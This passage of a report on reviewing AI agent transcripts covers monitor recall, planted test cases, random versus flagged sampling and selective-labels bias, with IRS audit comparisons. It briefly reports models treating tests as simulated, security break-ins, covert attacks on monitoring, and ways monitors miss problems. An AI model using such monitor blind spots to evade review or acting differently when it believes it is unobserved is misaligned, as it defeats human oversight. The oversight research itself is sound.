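The Mythos 5 result shows why the reason for a miss matters. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, in which it insisted that its surroundings were simulated, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. If the company had recorded only "monitor missed it", it might have lowered the monitor's threshold, but changing what the monitor reads was the better fix. Without the replay, the research model's case would have been recorded as a success, even though a model that wrote less might have escaped notice.

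Hindsight makes it easy to conclude that some stage should have caught a problem. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, but the company doesn't use them in hacking tests because they flag legitimate exercises too. The record should therefore include how many harmless items a proposed fix would flag. The programme can also mix the transcript in with ordinary ones and give them to someone who doesn't know what happened, to find out whether a reader could reasonably have recognised the problem.

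### Problems nobody has imagined

Planted cases resemble problems that somebody has already thought of. For example, *NovaFabric* (2026) reports that a tool for removing passwords and other credentials from agent logs caught all 14 that its developers had planted. The developers had designed those credentials to match the tool's rules, and they acknowledge that the test can't show whether the rules cover what real agents encounter. Testing a thousand more credentials of the same kinds would have narrowed the confidence interval for the catch rate without answering that question.

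Anthropic's tests before release had a similar gap. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Its models faced those conditions in the incidents, and the company has since added such an exercise.

Fresh real cases are the best source of new planted ones. When someone finds a problem late, a writer can produce several variants of it with different tools, tasks and wording. Some variants should stay hidden from the monitor's developers, because a case they have used to tune the monitor no longer tests it fairly. Adding variants keeps the collection up to date, but it still covers only problems that someone eventually found.

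Outside test writers bring different assumptions. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, found several new vulnerabilities and produced transcripts of covert attacks for later tests. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR (2026) published in October, also found new weaknesses. Outsiders can test only what their access and time allow, so reviewers still need to read random samples of unflagged outputs to find problems that no test writer has thought of.

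### Figures to publish

A programme can report its performance with a few figures, as long as it defines them in advance and keeps the definitions fixed.

| Figure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all runs that a monitor checked, for each source | A high total can hide a small source with no checks |
| Recall on planted cases | Share caught, with an interval, by type and subtlety | Easy or familiar cases raise it |
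| Time to detection | Median and longest delay between a problem and its discovery | It leaves out problems that nobody has found |
| Dismissals reversed | Share of a random sample of dismissed flags that a second reader overturns | Both readers may miss the same things |
| Age of the queue | Median and oldest age of open flags, with the number closed unread | Closing flags unread makes the queue look younger |

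In the running example, second readers with 80% recall would overturn about 4.5% of a random sample of the strict setting's dismissed flags, slightly below the true error rate of 5.7% (60 of about 1,060). If they reviewed only dismissals that somebody had already questioned, they would overturn a much higher share, which would reflect how those cases were chosen rather than how often the first readers make mistakes.

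Some of these figures get worse when review improves. In August, Anthropic discovered a break-in from January. The discovery would have raised its longest time to detection to about seven months, even though the company now knew about a break-in it had missed. A manager whose bonus depends on that figure has a reason not to search old records, so the programme should publish time to detection without making it a target.

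## Dividing a month of review hours

A review team catches the most problems this month by reading the transcripts that look worst. If it reads only those, it learns nothing about the others, and it will choose next month's transcripts based on that limited knowledge. Reading transcripts at random shows what the others contain, but it takes hours and seldom turns up a problem.

The largest AI companies read very little of either kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. Those 50 are selected by further automated filtering and summarising, and Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated the summarising or the human review.

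### Learning only from what people read

A *selective-labels problem* arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court, so a model that predicts missed court dates can learn only from the people judges released. In medicine, a closely related problem called *verification bias* affects estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients go on to have the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

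Reviewers have to decide which transcripts to open. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

The error can grow from month to month. Suppose agents do two kinds of work, coding and form-filling, with 10,000 transcripts of each a month. A risk model starts with the correct problem rate for both, and the team reads only the kind with the higher predicted rate, which is coding. The team fixes the problems it finds, so the coding rate falls by half a percentage point a month. Customers give the agents harder forms, so the form-filling rate rises by the same amount. Each month's reviews update the model's predicted rate for coding, but its predicted rate for form-filling stays at 1%.

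| Month | True rate, coding | True rate, forms | Problem items predicted | Actual problem items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 450 | 500 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 400 | 500 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 350 | 500 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 300 | 500 |

By month 5 the prediction has fallen by 40%, but the actual number hasn't changed. The team is also reading the safer kind of work, and will continue until about month 8, when the coding rate drops below 1%. By then 4.5% of the form-filling transcripts are problem items. If the estimated rate had been too high instead, the team would have reviewed more of that work and corrected the error.

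Fifty random form-filling transcripts a month would have contained about five problem items by the end of month 5, twice as many as the model predicted. That difference suggests, but does not prove, that the model underestimates problems in form-filling, and reviewers would have had no sign of it without reading those transcripts.

Statistical corrections can't replace the reviews that were never done. The usual method gives extra weight to the reviewed items that most resemble the unreviewed ones, which fails if nobody has reviewed anything similar. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions.

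### How the IRS chooses tax returns

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has faced this problem for decades. Its *operational audits* target returns that look likely to contain errors. Its *research audits* cover a stratified random sample of returns, which examiners check almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency trains its main risk score, the Discriminant Function, only on the research audits. The agency uses this score to rank returns for operational audits, but its past suspicions don't feed back into the score because the results of those audits aren't used in training.

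Research audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut them. *Tax Gap*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), puts the sample at about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year, 14,200 for 2015 and 3,400 for 2016. The IRS blames declining resources. Since then the sample has usually been 4,000. Each year's sample once included more than 2,500 people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. That fivefold cut roughly doubles the margin of error for this group.

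The IRS has also changed how it draws the sample. For the 2021 tax year, it grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of error, then drew 1,500 at random from those groups. It chose the other 2,500 because a model predicted a large change in tax for them. The IRS tried the old and new methods side by side on 2019 returns, which was the right test, but it dropped the old method before the results were complete. GAO found that the IRS had no plan for judging whether the new method worked.

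Even a random audit finds only what the examiner notices. The IRS adjusts for this, which raises its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO. Dividing by 0.8 in the running example is the same kind of adjustment, but much smaller.

Some of the agency's newer models avoid selective labels by looking for unusual relationships between the lines of current returns instead of learning from audit results. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, recommends using audit results to check and refine these models. It also suggests tracking the productive issues that examiners added and the model had not suggested. This applies directly to AI review, where a reader who opens a flagged transcript may find a different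 problem that the monitor missed, without spending extra review time.

### What a random share costs

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much there was. They treated the research audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew what an audit of any return would find. Each selection method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and got the results a year late.

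| Selection method | Tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same, with a tenth at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

*Adaptive bin sampling*, the researchers' own method, groups returns by predicted underpayment, selects more heavily from the riskier groups and picks at random within each group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz–Thompson correction gives an estimate that is right on average. In any one year, though, the estimate is about twice as variable as one from a fully random sample.

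The three methods that target risk found similar amounts of tax, and chance could explain the differences between them. A small random share therefore removed most of the bias with little loss in the tax found. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 10% for the method with a tenth at random, 15% for the random sample, 19% for pure targeting and 31% for adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still regard a biased estimate as unacceptable for much public policy. A company that uses its estimate only to plan its own reviews could reasonably accept a little bias for a steadier estimate.

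Pure targeting did well partly because its poor predictions led to mistaken audits of many ordinary returns. The researchers warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

### Who gets selected

Random audits can also show whether a selection rule treats one group unfairly. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it didn't consider race when selecting returns.

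Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate different selection rules, because operational audits can't show what auditing other claimants would have found. A rule that targeted overclaimed credits, as the IRS says its main programme for these claimants does, selected Black claimants more often than others, while a rule that targeted the most underreported tax of any kind selected them less often. The second rule would also have detected more unpaid tax, although each audit would have cost more.

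A review programme makes the same sort of choice when it decides which harms count most. For example, a monitor that looks for blunt wording might send transcripts from one group of customers to readers far more often than those from another. Checking only whether its flags are correct would not show how many problems it misses among politer customers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Tax errors are much more common than problem items in the running example. In Henderson and colleagues' test, 47% of randomly chosen returns led to a change of at least $200, so if a tenth of the 600 yearly audits were chosen at random, those 60 would find about 28 errors. Sixty random transcripts from the running example would contain 0.03 problem items on average. Choosing a small share of cases at random therefore improves a tax model quickly, but in AI review it is mainly a safeguard against large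 failures.

Even moderately rare problems are hard to measure this way. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) looked for faults in tests of AI agents, such as tasks that reveal their own answers. For each set of tests, the researchers aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, then weighted the results. They wanted 100 confirmed faults to measure recall but struggled to find that many. They estimated one automated check's recall at 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. If one item in 2,000 has a problem, finding 100 such items by random reading would take at least 200,000 readings.

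AI review has two advantages over tax auditing. Reading a harmless transcript intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy but requires no work from them, while a random audit burdens an honest taxpayer. A review programme can also plant invented cases among the real ones, which the IRS can't easily do with thousands of fake taxpayers.

### Four ways to spend 2,000 readings

In the running example, 500 of the month's million transcripts are problem items, and the monitor raises about 1,300 flags at the strict setting or 50,400 at the broad one. The limits in the table apply when readers find no problem items in the random sample. They use the rule of three, adjusted for the readers' 80% recall.

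| Plan | Problem items recognised | Most problem items the unflagged pool could hold | Finds in a month if 1% of that pool went bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 0.8 | about 1,870 | 16 |
| 2,000 broad flags | 13 | no limit | 0 |
| 1,300 strict flags, 700 random | 240 | about 5,350 | 5.6 |
| 1,300 strict flags, 500 random, 200 planted | 240 | about 7,490 | 4 |

Reading only random transcripts gives the tightest limit, but it misses 239 problem items that the same readers could have caught. Reading only broad flags is hard to justify because it catches about a twentieth as many problem items as reading strict flags would, and it provides no information about the transcripts the monitor left unflagged.

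Both plans that begin with strict flags catch 240, because this budget covers all of those flags and leaves 700 readings. Using 200 of the 700 for planted cases loosens the limit on the unflagged pool, but it also tests the 80% recall that all the limits depend on. If readers caught 160 of the 200, the 95% interval for their recall would run from 74% to 85%. GovAI asks AI companies to publish a similar figure, the share of planted attacks reaching human review that reviewers escalate.

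The plan with 200 planted cases is the best to start with. After two months the team would have 400 results, enough to estimate recall to within about four percentage points. It could then cut the planted cases to 50 a month and return the other 150 readings to the random sample.

The team could also use the spare time to reread dismissed flags. Moving 300 of the 700 random readings to dismissed flags would catch about 14 more problem items a month, but would raise the upper limit on problem items in the unflagged pool to about 9,360. The change is worthwhile once several months of random readings have found nothing, but not in the first month, when a large failure could still be hidden.

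### Three changes to the assumptions

Park and colleagues found that their ranking by review value kept its advantage at other budgets and base rates. The best way to divide hours depends more on these conditions. The table below repeats the comparison with 50 problem items instead of 500, then with 1,000 readings instead of 2,000, and then with recall that falls as the workload rises. In the last case, readers recognise 80% of problem items if they read up to 1,000 transcripts a month, and this rate falls by two percentage points for every further 100. The added row shows what happens if the team reads strict flags and then stops.

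| Plan | Original case | Lower base rate | Half the budget | Recall falls with load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Broad flags | 13 | 1.3 | 6 | 10 |
| Strict flags and random | 240 | 24 | 120 | 180 |
| Strict flags, random and planted | 240 | 24 | 120 | 180 |
| Strict flags only | 240 | 24 | 185 | 222 |

Starting with the strict flags is the right choice in every column, better than starting with the broad flags by a factor of about 18 or more. But in the last two columns, the random and planted readings involve a tradeoff.

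At the lower base rate, the plans rank in the same order, but the work becomes more discouraging. The strict setting still raises about 1,030 flags, and only 30 are correct. Readers spend about seven hours on flags for each problem item they recognise, up from less than one. They may also miss more, since problems are rarer in their queue. With only 24 problem items found a month, chance can easily move the count by five either way, so the organisation will need planted cases to notice a fall in recall.

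With half the budget, the readers can't finish the strict flags. If they kept the original proportions, they would read 650 flags and 350 random transcripts, and would find 65 fewer problem items a month than if they read only flags. Each random transcript they read now means finding about 0.18 fewer problem items. Budgets do fall sharply; GAO reported that by May 2025 the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its key examiners and revenue officers.

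Cutting the random sample to zero would be a mistake, because the organisation would then read nothing from the unflagged pool. A better choice is 900 flags and 100 random transcripts. This gives up about 18 problem items, or fewer if the team skips the lowest-scoring flags. If problems began to appear in 1% of the unflagged pool, the team would have about a 90% chance of finding one within three months by reading 100 random transcripts a month, or a 94% chance of finding one in the first month by reading 350.

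When recall falls with load, the 700 extra readings reduce the problems the team catches from 222 to 180. If the team added only 100 random readings to the flags, it would still catch 216. The figures assume that a heavy month makes every reading worse. If people only tire towards the end of a shift, they can read the flags first and lose little by adding random transcripts later. That would mean giving up the mixed queue, which hides whether a transcript was flagged, so the team should first check whether readers miss more planted cases late in the day.

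The decline in recall is invented, but without planted cases the organisation could easily mistake a real decline for an improvement in the agents. With 200 planted cases, readers would catch about 120 instead of 160, a difference too large to be due to chance.

### When to change the split

The team should decide in advance what would make it move hours, since a bad month is a poor time to invent a rule.

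When a reviewer finds a problem in the random sample, the team could use 50 of the next month's random readings to search transcripts from the same tool, task or account. If reviewers find nothing, no more than about 7% of those transcripts are likely to be problem items, and the 50 readings can go back to the random sample. If they find several, the monitor needs a new rule, and the flags it produces should join the main queue. The team must leave problems found in the search out of its estimate for the pool, because those transcripts weren't chosen at random from the whole pool. With 700 random readings a month, two finds in three months would happen only about 5% of the time if the pool held 200 problem items. A second find is therefore a good reason to enlarge the random sample, even if that means reviewing fewer of the weakest flags.

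A fall in the share of flags that readers confirm is harder to interpret, because very different changes can produce the same figure.

| What changed | Strict flags | Flags confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,300 | 240 | 18% |
| Problem items halved | 1,150 | 120 | 10% |
| Monitor's recall halved | 1,150 | 120 | 10% |
| False flags doubled | 2,300 | 240, if people read them all | 10% |
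| Readers' recall fell to 45% | 1,300 | 135 | 10% |

If false flags surge, the team will see it in the number of flags, and should repair the monitor or raise its threshold before cutting the random sample. If the readers' recall falls, the team can detect it with planted cases in the reading queue, and should lighten the load or add second readings. But the number of flags falls both when the agents improve and when the monitor gets worse. The random sample can't quickly distinguish these either, since the unflagged pool would hold 100 problem items if the agents had improved and 350 if the monitor had got worse, and 700 readings would usually find none of them. The team has to run planted cases through the monitor to find out. Until then, it shouldn't treat a falling count as good news or release any reviewers.

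A lower share of correct flags can also be acceptable. In an IRS pilot that TIGTA describes, a new selection model would have raised more tax per hour of examination but led to more audits that changed nothing. If a new monitor finds fewer but much more serious problems, the team should judge it by the harm prevented per hour.

A sudden surge of flags needs a different response, because no division of hours can cover it. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to review at 50 a week. In the running example, 5,000 extra flags would take 833 hours, or two and a half months of the whole budget. The team should pause the agents involved, group the flags by likely cause and read a few from each group. It also needs to reserve some hours for acting on what reviewers find. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person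 began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

The team should change the split when a new model or use arrives, before any problem appears. Ye and colleagues caution that estimates of an AI's reliability from a pilot study may not carry over to different models, prompts or groups of people. In the first month, the team could use 300 of its existing 700 readings for a random sample from the new source. If all 300 were clean, the limit on that source's problem rate would be 1.25%. The team should also test the monitor on planted cases written for the new source, since its old recall and false-positive rate may no longer apply.

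The team can also read a few transcripts chosen for a reason. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests runs that hit an error or a length limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. These are good places to look for unfamiliar problems, but transcripts chosen this way don't belong in the random sample. The team should record each transcript's inclusion probability at the time it was drawn, because changing the split mid-month gives earlier and later transcripts different chances of selection.
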